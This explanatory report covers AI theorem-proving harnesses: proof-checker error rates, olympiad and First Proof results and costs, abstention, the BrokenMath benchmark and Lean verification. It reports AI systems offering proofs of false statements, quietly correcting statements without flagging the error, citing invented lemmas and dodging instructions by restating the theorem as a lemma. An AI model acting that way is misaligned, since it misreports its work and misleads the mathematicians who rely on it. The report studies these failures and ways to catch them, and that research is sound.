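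| Both trained versions, 14 of 16 | 40.6% | 17.0% | 63% | 21% |
| Both trained versions, 12 of 16 | 69.1% | 25.4% | 65% | 23% |

The team chose a rule that rejects four out of five correct proofs. That would be far too strict for a journal, but it suits this system because accepting a wrong proof does more harm than rejecting a correct one. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where a later round can revise it, and it can still become the final answer, whereas accepting a wrong proof can end the search. If the rule allowed just two dissenting checks out of 16, the harness would accept about one more wrong proof for every extra correct one.

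These rates come from a deliberately difficult sample, with many wrong proofs that had scored well, so the checkers probably accept a smaller share of ordinary wrong drafts. The 1.1% represents only two proofs, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 2.7%. The last column assumes the rates stay the same on harder problems, which nobody has shown.

Writing more drafts can also backfire when the model can't solve a problem at all, because every draft is wrong and each one gives the checker another chance to accept a false proof. With a false acceptance rate of only 0.1% and independent mistakes, the chance of accepting at least one of 384 wrong drafts would be 32%. The Nemotron system avoided this on Problem 6 of the olympiad. The team let the search run past the deadline, through all eight rounds and up to 1,728 drafts, and the harness never accepted a proof. This is encouraging evidence that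 a strict panel can keep rejecting wrong proofs throughout a long search, though it comes from one problem.

### Checkers that share the writer's errors

If checks made independent mistakes, a harness could reach almost any level of confidence by repeating them. For example, suppose the checker has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and one draft in ten is correct on a given problem. Requiring two independent passes changes the rates to 0.81 and 0.01, which makes an accepted proof 90% likely to be correct. Requiring three raises that to about 99%.

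Repeated checks by the same model are not independent, because the same mistake that led the model to write a false step can also lead it to approve that step. Suppose the model never detects the errors in 5% of wrong proofs. Then it will accept at least 5% of wrong proofs, however many times it checks them. If one draft in ten is correct, an accepted proof has at most a 69% chance of being correct, even if the model never rejects a correct proof.

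In the Nemotron tests, the competition panel accepted 25 of the 300 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. Another lost one point for a formality. The last scored zero because it relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and its answer has an explicit counterexample. All three versions of the model had checked this proof eight times each and given it full marks every time. If its mistakes were independent, a checker that missed the error 80% of the time would miss it in all 24 checks only about once in 200 tries. Further checks by the same models would probably not have caught the error.

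Adding a second checker helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. The fine-tuned version on its own accepted eight wrong proofs. The reinforcement-trained version rejected six of those eight, but the original model rejected only two. The original model and the fine-tuned version tend to accept the same wrong proofs. The original rejects about 68% of wrong proofs in general, so it would have rejected five or six of the eight if the two models' mistakes had been unrelated.

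With 128 proof drafts from the reinforcement-trained version, 13 problems had an accepted proof. Adding 128 drafts from the fine-tuned version raised that number to 18. Five of the 18 had an accepted proof only from the fine-tuned version, and doubling the reinforcement-trained version's drafts produced an accepted proof for just one of those five.

Still, a model can check its own work reliably. The table below shows the single-model runs, in which each accepted proof had received at least 60 perfect scores from the model that wrote it. The jury marked each proof out of 7.

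| Version of the model | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury's marks for those proofs | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 145 | 161 |
| Reinforcement-trained | 23 | 152 | 161 |
| Fine-tuned | 21 | 147 | 147 |

The original model lost 16 marks, so at least three of the proofs it accepted had faults that it had missed 60 or more times. The fine-tuned version lost no marks. Training a model to check proofs evidently helped, although the fine-tuned version accepted its own proofs for slightly fewer problems.

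The jury is a weak point in all these measurements because it is also made up of language models. At the olympiad deadline, the system's internal scores and the jury's scores both predicted a total of about 32 points, but the official graders awarded 30. The entire difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models overrated proofs that earned one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that AI checkers share a blind spot. If they are right, the jury counted some wrong proofs as correct, and the true rates of false acceptance are higher than those in the first table.

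Other research has also found AI judges too generous. *QEDBench* (2026) compared them with human experts on university-level proofs and found that the judges gave higher scores on average. The largest gap was 0.18, for Claude Opus 4.5. The AI graders in the Ramanujan Challenge, by contrast, marked down more than a quarter of the correct proofs. A user therefore can't apply a and b from one study to another model or another kind of mathematics.

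Starting a fresh conversation for the checker doesn't remove this problem. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025), separate instances of GPT-5 write and check the proofs, followed by a formal check in Lean. The paper nevertheless opens with a notice that readers should not take any of its "proofs" as correct while verification continues. Separate instances don't see each other's reasoning, but they have the same weights and so are likely to share many misconceptions.

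### Olympiad results from 2024 to 2026

Olympiads provide the longest public record of AI systems proving theorems unaided, although their problems are shorter than research problems and designed to have a solution. At IMO 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 used formal methods and together scored one point below the gold-medal threshold. Language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose scored far lower, and in spring 2025 leading models still did poorly on the USA Mathematical Olympiad.

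A few months later, at IMO 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Gemini Deep Think each solved five problems completely, writing their proofs in ordinary prose. Google DeepMind announced its gold-medal result as official. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports a score of 35 out of 42, but that figure comes from the company itself. Official graders can confirm that a submitted proof is correct, but not how a company produced it.

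Researchers soon showed that the loop could account for much of this progress. As Moshkov and colleagues recount, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems by running models that were already public in a loop that checked and revised their proofs. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that a similar loop took the company's M3 model above the human gold threshold on IMO 2025 and the 2026 USA olympiad. Because this is a company's claim about its own product, it deserves less weight than an official score.

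The Nemotron system officially scored 30 points at IMO 2026, one more than the gold-medal cutoff. It earned full marks on four of the six problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The harness had not accepted a proof for either of those two, so it submitted its best-scoring attempts. Without the two points they earned, the system would have missed gold with 28. Submitting a doubtful proof carries no risk at an olympiad, unlike in research, because a wrong proof doesn't lose marks.

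The system finished the four full-mark proofs within 76 minutes of the start of their four-and-a-half-hour sessions. Difficulty varied widely even among these four. The system generated about 5.6 million tokens before proving Problem 1 and 227 million before proving Problem 2. The whole run took 2.3 billion tokens and about 4,800 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s.

Nearly all the work after the first 100 minutes had brought no improvement by the deadline. When the team let the search for Problem 6 continue, it found a better attempt after 8 hours and 25 minutes. Independent mathematicians gave this attempt 4 out of 7, without access to the official marking scheme. The three extra points are unofficial and took another 890 chip-hours. The system's attempt at Problem 3 never improved.

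### How the First Proof harnesses work

ProofCouncil combines a strong model, which in June was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with several others. Nature describes an advisory council of three chatbots that vets or improves ChatGPT's answers. The other models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so they were less likely to repeat ChatGPT's mistakes. Scientific American explains that such scaffolding also makes a model check its work and keep going when it would otherwise have stopped.

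Moonshot, which used only ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, produced about 20 million tokens in June, while the direct calls to ChatGPT produced fewer than half a million. Several of Moonshot's developers also worked on a later harness, Ansatz. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes Ansatz's design in detail.

Ansatz builds a proof from separately checked claims, whereas the Nemotron system drafts and judges whole proofs. A main agent assigns directions to several workers, which develop arguments in parallel. A fresh verifier reviews each claim a worker submits. If the verifier accepts the claim, the harness stores it with a list of the earlier claims its proof needs. A curator agent tracks open questions, failed approaches and counterexamples, and rates how promising each direction looks. Workers consult these ratings when they choose their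 next step.

Letting workers share accepted claims suits research problems, where a failed attempt may still produce a useful lemma. It also makes the verifier's mistakes more harmful, because other workers can build on a false claim. The harness can limit the damage by withdrawing the claim and automatically removing everything that depends on it, but only after a person or program finds the error, which the verifier has already missed once.

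### What the extra computing bought

The published costs allow these harnesses to be compared with a direct call to the underlying model. "Extra cost per additional proof" is how much more a harness costs than the direct call in the same round, divided by how many more correct proofs it produces.

| Round and system | Cost | Correct proofs | Cost per correct proof | Extra cost per additional proof |
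|---|---|---|---|---|
| June: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, direct | $117 | 5 | $23 | |
| June: ProofCouncil | $3,186 | 6 | $531 | $3,069 |
| June: Moonshot | $4,799 | 5 | $960 | No additional proof |
| October: GPT-6 Astra, direct | $36 | 7 | $5 | |
| October: ProofCouncil | $1,888 | 9 | $210 | $926 |

The June figure makes ProofCouncil look worse than it should, because it counts the problem that the harness lost to a server fault. Excluding that problem, each additional proof cost about $1,540. By October this had fallen to $926. Part of that improvement could be luck, since each figure depends on a lead of only two problems.

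Moonshot solved the same five problems as the direct calls to ChatGPT but cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil, which brought in other companies' models, solved two problems that ChatGPT had failed. These results are what one would expect if a model is poor at catching its own errors, but the two harnesses differ in many other ways and each had only one run.

Abouzaid and colleagues' cost breakdown also shows that ProofCouncil spent much more on the problems that ChatGPT failed. It spent between $313 and $951 on each of these five problems, or 93% of its total, and two of the five proofs passed. On the four problems that both systems solved (1, 2, 7 and 9), it spent between $36 and $86 each. The harness apparently stopped early when a proof passed its own checks and kept working when it didn't, so a low cost was a sign of a good proof. Cost was a weaker sign for Moonshot, which averaged $393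 on the problems it solved and $567 on those it failed. One of its cheapest answers was to Problem 4, where it proved the wrong theorem.

A large budget doesn't guarantee correct proofs, because a loop can only select and improve what its base model is able to write. In June, Momus produced one correct proof at an estimated cost of $1,014, though technical faults spoiled its run. In October, First Proof put the cost of Humanize at about $2,000, and all of Humanize's answers had major errors.

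Nobody has yet compared a harness with many direct calls at the same total cost. For the price of ProofCouncil's October run, a user could have run GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems 52 times. If Astra had a one-in-ten chance per attempt of solving a problem it had missed, at least one of 52 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. The user would then have to find a correct proof among about 47 wrong ones. With the checker from the earlier example, half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. This comparison would show how much of ProofCouncil's advantage comes from criticism and revision and how much comes from repeated attempts.

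Expert time can matter more than any of these bills. Suppose a mathematician checks all ten of a system's answers at c dollars each. In October, each correct proof would then have cost a total of (36 + 10c)/7 dollars from GPT-6 Astra and (1,888 + 10c)/9 dollars from ProofCouncil. The two are equal when c is about $645. Below that, the direct call gives more correct proofs for the money. For a difficult proof that takes a specialist several days to check, ProofCouncil is probably cheaper overall.

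## Letting the system decline to answer

Finding the error in a wrong proof takes time, and if nobody looks for it, it carries over into later work. A system can avoid both problems by abstaining, which means returning no answer when it doesn't trust its own proof. Abstention was rare in June, when only about five of the 22 failed answers came with a warning that they were incomplete.

Two numbers describe how well a system abstains. Coverage is the share of problems it answers, and precision is the share of its answers that are correct. A system that answers eight of ten problems and gets six right has 80% coverage and 75% precision. Either number is easy to inflate on its own, because a system can get full coverage by answering everything and can often get perfect precision by answering only the easiest problem.

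### When an answer is worth submitting

In the simplest version of the negative scoring that First Proof introduced in October, a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and no answer scores 0. If a proof is correct with probability p, submitting it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above 1/2. A proof with a 60% chance of being correct gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 30% chance loses 0.4.

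More generally, suppose a correct proof gains G and a wrong one loses L. Submitting is worthwhile if pG − (1 − p)L > 0, which means

p > L / (G + L).

The threshold for giving an answer depends on whether anyone will check the proof. Suppose a correct proof would save a mathematician ten days, and checking any proof takes her two. She gains eight days from a correct proof and loses two on a wrong one, so the system should show her any proof with more than a 20% chance of being correct. If nobody will check the proof, and a wrong one does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold rises to 95%.

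Olympiads don't deduct points for a wrong proof (L is zero), so it made sense for Moshkov and colleagues to let the Nemotron system submit proofs it hadn't accepted.

The October referees could give any score from −1 to 1, which slightly changes the threshold for submitting an answer. If correct proofs averaged 0.8 and wrong ones −0.6, the threshold would be 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. First Proof's headline figure complicates the decision more, because it was the number of correct answers, which wrong answers don't reduce. A team that cared most about that figure would still have submitted everything.

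### Aletheia's refusals in February

Google DeepMind's Aletheia already abstained in the first round, when both of its agents either wrote "No solution found" or ran out of time on Problems 1, 3, 4 and 6. Feng and colleagues made abstaining a design goal because expert checking is scarce, and they suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solved problems for greater accuracy.

One of the refusals came from a final review. After the agents finished, Gemini 3 Deep Think marked each answer as correct, wrong or fixable. It rejected an answer to Problem 3, revised two others and passed the remaining ten unchanged.

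Each agent therefore had a coverage of 60%. One got four of its six answers right and the other got five, for a precision of 67% and 83%. The second figure falls to 67% if the disputed proof for Problem 8 is counted as wrong. Of the three answers that the experts didn't accept, the review had passed two as correct and had revised the third without removing its fatal flaw. One of the two it passed used an archaic meaning of a technical term, so it answered a different question.

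The public models in the organisers' February trials answered all ten problems, with a precision of 20% at best. Aletheia did much better, but it was also a stronger system, and experts have not judged what it would have submitted for the four problems it declined. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of its advantage came from good judgement about when to stop and how much from greater skill at proving things.

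### Siege's refusals in October

Siege is a skill, a set of written instructions that Anthropic supplies for its Claude models. In October, First Proof ran Claude Opus 5.5 with Siege, allowing one attempt per problem. The system declined to answer Problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10 and scored zero on each, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*.

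An older skill for contest problems, Anthropic's *math-olympiad*, shows how written instructions can lead to a refusal. It tells Claude to say "no confident solution" when it has none, on the grounds that a confident wrong answer is worse. To find out whether a proof deserves confidence, Claude uses several checks:

- The checker sees a clean copy of the proof without the reasoning that produced it, because seeing the reasoning makes it more likely to agree.
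- If a special case of the theorem would settle a famous open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, the proof must have a gap.
- If the proof is suspiciously short, Claude extracts the general lemma behind it and looks for small counterexamples. For example, a proof about two particular matrices might rely on AB = BA. Some pairs of 2 × 2 matrices break that rule, so the proof needs a reason why it holds for this pair.
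- If the same gap appears twice, Claude steps back and looks for a different argument.

Siege's own rule for declining may differ from this. First Proof published the system logs, so outsiders can look for the reason behind each refusal, which may not always be mathematical. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of proof search with several AI agents, describes a run in which the prover wrongly claimed to have resolved a problem. Two of the three verifiers found the proof faulty. The third never reviewed it because the call to the model failed, but the harness recorded the error as a rejection, so the stored verdict looked unanimous.

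Treating an error as a rejection is a safe default, but it can discard a correct proof. A harness should record server faults and timeouts separately from mathematical objections. Otherwise its developers can't tell whether low coverage comes from caution or from technical failures.

The table compares Siege with the other October systems. First Proof's chart marks only five problems as unsubmitted, all of them Siege's, so the other systems have full coverage. The last column uses the simple rule of +1, −1 and 0. The official totals differ because the referees could give scores in between.

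| System | Coverage | Correct answers | Precision | Simple score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 100% | 9 | 90% | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 7 | 70% | 4 |
| Siege | 50% | 3 | 60% | 1 |
| MerLean | 100% | 4 | 40% | −2 |
| Humanize | 100% | 0 | 0% | −10 |

The simple score on n problems equals n × coverage × (2 × precision − 1). Siege solved one fewer problem than MerLean but scored three points higher, because it gave two wrong answers and MerLean gave six. Humanize would have scored ten points higher if it had returned no answers.

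These results don't show whether abstaining raised Siege's precision, because that depends on the proofs it would have submitted for the five problems it declined. If all five would have been wrong, its precision without abstention would have been 30%, and declining doubled it. If three would have been correct, its precision would have been 60% either way, and declining only reduced the number of correct proofs it submitted. If four or five would have been correct, declining lowered its precision.

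ProofCouncil missed only one problem in the whole round, so it must have solved at least four of the five that Siege declined. GPT-6 Astra missed three, so it solved at least two of them. AI could therefore solve most of the declined problems, but these systems used other models and had web search, so their results don't show whether Siege could have solved them too. Siege's precision of three out of five is also uncertain because it gave so few answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%.

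In its next round, planned for January 2027, First Proof could directly check whether each system declines the right problems by asking for its best draft even when it declines. The referees would grade the declined drafts along with the others, without knowing which were which, and the official score would ignore them. This would add to the referees' work.

### Proving statements that are false

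A false statement is a clear test of abstention because it has no correct proof. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) built 504 such statements from 2025 competition problems. GPT-5-mini used an official or verified solution to turn each problem into a false but plausible statement. A former olympiad medallist then improved the wording and discarded statements that were meaningless or too obviously false. In one original problem, the task is to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation, and the only solution is zero everywhere. The altered task is to prove that a nonzero solution exists.

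The team gave the false statements to ten models and counted how often each model tried to prove them instead of noticing or correcting the error. GPT-5-mini classified each response three times, and the majority label matched the human label for 95% of the 250 responses checked. GPT-5 did best, trying to prove 29.0% of the false statements. The table gives the rates for four of the models. Its last two columns split the 321 proof-style problems by whether the model had proved the original, true version, as judged by a small AI grader.

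| Model | All false statements | Proof-style only | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 38.9% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Grok-4 | 43.4% | 44.6% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 67.3% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

Most of the models were much more likely to offer a proof of a false statement when the original problem was too hard for them. This is a concern for unsupervised work, because those are the problems on which a system most needs to stop. Even when GPT-5 could prove the true version, it offered a proof of the false one about a fifth of the time.

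Models did even worse with false statements that appeared to be their own. The researchers asked a model to propose a theorem, secretly replaced its reply with a false one, and then asked the model to prove it. This raised the rate of false proofs by up to 15.6 percentage points. The setting is artificial, but a harness that generates its own lemmas faces a similar risk. If half the lemmas it tries are false, and the model offers a proof of every true one and 39% of the false ones, then 28% of the lemmas with a proof will be false.

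Petrov and colleagues also tried several remedies:

- Telling the model to check the statement before proving it cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1 points. Most of the gain came from responses that corrected the statement without mentioning the error, so a user who didn't compare the two versions could think that the original was true.
- A loop of checking and revising lowered the rate by 12.5 points for the small Qwen3-4B and 7.6 for the much larger Qwen3-235B.
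- Choosing the best of four responses, with the same model as judge, helped by 5.4 and 8.6 points. The judge often preferred a false proof to an honest response among the four.
- Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on about 13,000 examples, mostly of good responses to false statements, lowered its rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%.

All these models date from 2025, so their rates can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to offer proofs of fewer false ones (correlation −0.62), which is a reason to expect newer models to do better. But DeepSeek-V3.1 solved the third-highest share of the original problems and had the worst rate on false ones. The test also stops at undergraduate level, and research statements can be false in ways that take specialists months to notice. In June 2026, Momus was still trying to prove the wrong answer to two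 First Proof problems.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theorems in theoretical computer science, also takes this precaution. It adapts BrokenMath's prompts and includes checks for false premises, unsupported citations and unproved steps. These should help a prover stop before it gives a flawed proof, but the theorems come from published papers, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a current model would claim to prove a false one.

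### Whether stated confidence helps

The rule for submitting a proof requires an estimate of p, and the obvious way to get one is to ask the model. The model's estimates are calibrated if they match how often its proofs are correct. For example, about 80% of the proofs it rates at 80% should be correct. To test this, researchers would collect an estimate with each proof, have experts grade the proofs without seeing the estimates, and compare the estimates with the grades.

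BrokenMath includes a narrower experiment in which two Qwen models answered each statement 16 times and reported their confidence in each response. The researchers then kept either the most or the least confident response. Keeping the most confident one did not really improve either model's results, but keeping the least confident one lowered Qwen3-235B's rate of false proofs by 6.4 points, possibly because the model reported less confidence when it had detected a problem. A method that used the models' internal data did not help.

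This is evidence against using stated confidence to catch false statements, at least with these older models. It doesn't measure how well confidence predicts whether a proof of a true statement is correct, which matters more for a test like First Proof.

A model's confidence ratings can be useful even if they are inaccurate, as long as proofs that are more likely to be correct get higher ratings. Suppose 60% of the proofs rated at 90% confidence are correct, and 20% of those rated at 60%. Under the simple scoring rule, a user who knows this record should submit only the proofs rated at 90%. If proofs are equally likely to be correct at every rating, adjusting the ratings won't help the user choose which to submit.

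A harness can also estimate p from its own checks. If the Nemotron system had submitted only the four proofs that passed its own checks at the 2026 olympiad, it would have had 67% coverage and 100% precision. The amount of computing a proof takes is a less reliable sign of whether it is correct. Both Aletheia agents used far more computing on Problem 7 than on any previous problem, but one produced a correct proof and the other a critically flawed one.

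Users need a long record of graded proofs before they can rely on any of these signals. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence in each of ten proofs, but its true success rate is 70%. It would have about a 15% chance of getting nine or more right, so a single First Proof round could easily make it look well calibrated. With 50 proofs, its chance of getting at least 90% right would be less than 0.1%.

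## Checking proofs by machine

Repeated checks, AI graders and stated confidence all depend on a language model's judgement, and the Nemotron models approved some wrong proofs dozens of times. A formal proof avoids this problem because an ordinary program checks every step. Until recently, few research results had formal proofs. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) describes writing them as "excruciatingly tedious". AI systems can now do much of this work. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, it released a formal proof along with the paper.

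### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. Most of the definitions come from Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. The table shows a theorem about even numbers in prose and in Lean.

| Prose | Lean |
|---|---|
| Let a and b be natural numbers. | `theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ)` |
| Suppose a and b are each twice some number. | `(ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :` |
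| Then a + b is twice some number. | `∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by` |
| Proof. Choose k with a = 2k. | `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha` |
| Choose m with b = 2m. | `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb` |
| Then a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), so n = k + m works. | `exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩` |

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", and `ha` and `hb` name the two assumptions. The first three lines are the statement, and the rest is the proof.

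Commands such as `obtain` and `rw` are tactics, small programs that build a proof term, which is the complete formal argument. In this example, the term is a function that takes a, b and proofs of the two assumptions, and returns the number k + m with a proof that a + b = 2(k + m). Lean treats the statement as a type, which specifies what a proof of it must contain. A small program called the kernel checks that the term has this type. If someone changed k + m in the last line to k + m + 1, the term would have to include a proof that a + b = 2(k + m + 1). No such proof exists, so Lean would reject the file.

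With this design, people don't have to trust whatever found the proof. A tactic can have bugs, and a language model can guess, but the proof counts only if the kernel accepts the resulting term. The kernel could have bugs too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had some, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

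Passing a machine check is much stronger evidence for a proof than unanimous approval from a panel of AI graders. But it establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, given the definitions in the file.

### What a passed check leaves open

The formal statement may differ from the problem that people wanted to solve. Statement fidelity means that the two say the same thing, and a single wrong symbol can destroy it. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conclusion in Lean should be:

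`∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q`

Suppose someone types an arrow in place of the second ∧:

`∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → n = p + q`

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The second version requires two numbers that add up to n if both are prime. Taking p = q = 4 works for every n, because 4 isn't prime and a conditional with a false condition counts as true. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this version, and the theorem could still be named `goldbach`.

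A good way to catch such a mistake is to test the statement on a case where it should be false. The number 11 isn't the sum of two primes, because one of them would have to be 2 and the other 9, which isn't prime. But 4 and 4 also satisfy the faulty statement for n = 11, so it can't express the conjecture.

A definition can cause the same problem less visibly. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example that defines n as the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But a Lean function that returns the least element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0, and Lean then accepts theorems about a number that the original text failed to define.

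Parts of the proof may also be missing. The command `sorry` closes any goal without proving it, so that people can compile a draft. An author can also add an axiom, even the theorem itself, which Lean accepts without proof. A prose paper published with the Lean file may contain a different argument, which the kernel does not check.

Translation errors become a much larger problem when AI systems write the statements too. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who disputed this claim. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised and said that none of them was accurate. Another, Brian Nugent, found that the results proved in algebraic geometry were already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the faithfulness of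 the translations mainly with other AI systems. These comments cover only some of the books, but they are a good reason to have people read AI-written statements.

Sometimes the dispute is over whether the theorem proved matches the one announced. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the proof gives only a weak form of existence. The official problem text excludes that form unless the solver also proves further properties. The kernel can't settle this disagreement, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the problem text.

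### How to audit a formal proof

A reader can check for these problems in four steps:

1. Read the statement and every definition it depends on, and test them on small cases. For most research results, this takes someone who knows both Lean and the subject.
2. List the axioms. The command `#print axioms` shows everything a theorem assumes, and an unfinished part appears as `sorryAx`. Lean has three standard axioms, so any others need an explanation.
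3. Recompile the files on a different machine and check the result with a kernel that other people wrote.
4. If there is a prose paper, compare its lemmas with those in the Lean proof.

In November 2026, mathematicians did most of this for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

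The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. Volunteers put it in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. The volunteers therefore didn't have to read 17 million lines to check that no definition had changed. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems relied only on the three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted the proof. According to the communities' full statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. The checkers also checked an inert export,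 so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

This is about as thorough as a machine check can be at present. But nobody could compare the code with a full prose proof, because Alpöge had published only a four-page note. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since written a draft that explains the methods. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

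### Searching for proofs in Lean

A system that writes in Lean can use the checker while it works, not just at the end. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this approach on hundreds of open problems. The framework, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has `sorry` where the proof should be. Markers show which parts of the file the system may change, and a validator checks at the end that the statement has not changed.

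The basic agent is a loop in which Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean compiles it, and any error messages go back to the model for the next edit. If a `sorry` remains at the end of a session, the model adds a comment recording the session's findings, and the next session starts from there. Several copies of this loop can run at once without sharing anything.

The full agent adds AlphaProof, the system from the 2024 olympiad, and a shared pool of unfinished proofs. AlphaProof tries to fill the remaining gaps and can also report that a proposed lemma is false. A cheaper model compares the unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty and gives them Elo ratings, like those of chess players, which help determine which proofs the agent works on next. The ratings are needed because Lean's check alone can't distinguish a nearly finished proof from a hopeless one.

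The run on Erdős problem 125 shows how the components work together. Take all the numbers whose base-3 digits are only 0 and 1, and add each of them to every number whose base-4 digits are only 0 and 1. The question is whether the sums have positive lower density, which roughly means that their share of the numbers up to N stays above some fixed positive level as N grows. Gemini outlined a proof that they don't. AlphaProof proved the easier lemmas but not the main one. Gemini then split that lemma into smaller claims about places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, and after several more edits AlphaProof proved all of them.

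The full agent tried all 353 Erdős problems that then had a Lean statement in a public collection, stopping work on a problem after 3,000 sessions without a proof. It solved nine, or 2.5%, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures, or 9%, from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences and their properties.

Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting failed attempts. If all 353 attempts had cost $300 each, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The true figure could be higher, since a failed search could run for 3,000 sessions.

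Fixing the statement in advance avoids some, but not all, of the trouble that Aletheia had on the Erdős problems, where most of its technically correct answers addressed unintended readings. In the Lean statements for problems 125 and 741(i), "density" meant natural density, the limit of a set's share of the numbers up to N as N grows. Some sets have no such limit, which can make a question about it easier to settle. After the agent proved these versions, the problems' wording changed to "lower density" and "upper density", and the agent solved the corrected versions too.

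In a separate project, the agent solved a problem by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The team found a candidate counterexample by numerical calculation, and the agent proved that it worked. The final result wasn't autonomous because people supplied a decisive idea, although each of the agent's Lean proofs was.

Gemini wrote the Lean statements for the OEIS conjectures, which made mistakes more likely, so the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms of the sequence. The 44 successes are the results that human reviewers then found to be correctly stated and previously unproven. Their review was still necessary because checking the opening terms can catch errors in a definition but not in the statement of the conjecture about it.

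The failed attempts resemble ChatGPT's failures in the June First Proof round. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that was a slightly reworded version of the theorem, even after being told not to. It also described some unproved lemmas as established results that turned out not to exist. Three referees had to catch an invented theorem of this kind in a prose proof, whereas a missing proof in Lean leaves a `sorry` that any user can find in seconds.

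Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the basic agent on the nine Erdős problems that the full agent had solved, and it solved all of them. The full agent cost a fifth to a half as much as the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof alone and loops that used smaller Gemini models solved none. This suggests that a strong base model and feedback from Lean matter more than the elaborate search, except on the hardest problems. But the comparison included only those nine problems, so it doesn't show how many of the other 344 the basic agent would have solved.

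The successes were mostly in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where Mathlib has good coverage and problems often break into manageable pieces. In other fields, a system may have to formalise much of the background before it can state the theorem.

### Why ProofBench no longer separates the best systems

By October 2026, the leading models had solved almost all the problems in a standard test of formal proof. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) gives each system 100 private problems, mostly from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams, stated in both prose and Lean. Lean experts wrote the formal statements, and others reviewed them. A language model gets 40 turns per problem to search Mathlib and test code, without internet access, and it can submit one proof.

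As of 29 October, four systems had scored 100%: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialised system from Logical Intelligence. Four more models had scored 99%. Sonnet cost an average of $0.56 per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which dates from February, scored 26%.

AlephProver's result took two runs. In the first, it had a limit of $75 per problem and missed one exercise from a well-known algebraic geometry textbook. Its developer asked for a higher limit, and in the second run it proved that exercise for $113. The other entrants ran only once, so AlephProver had a small advantage.

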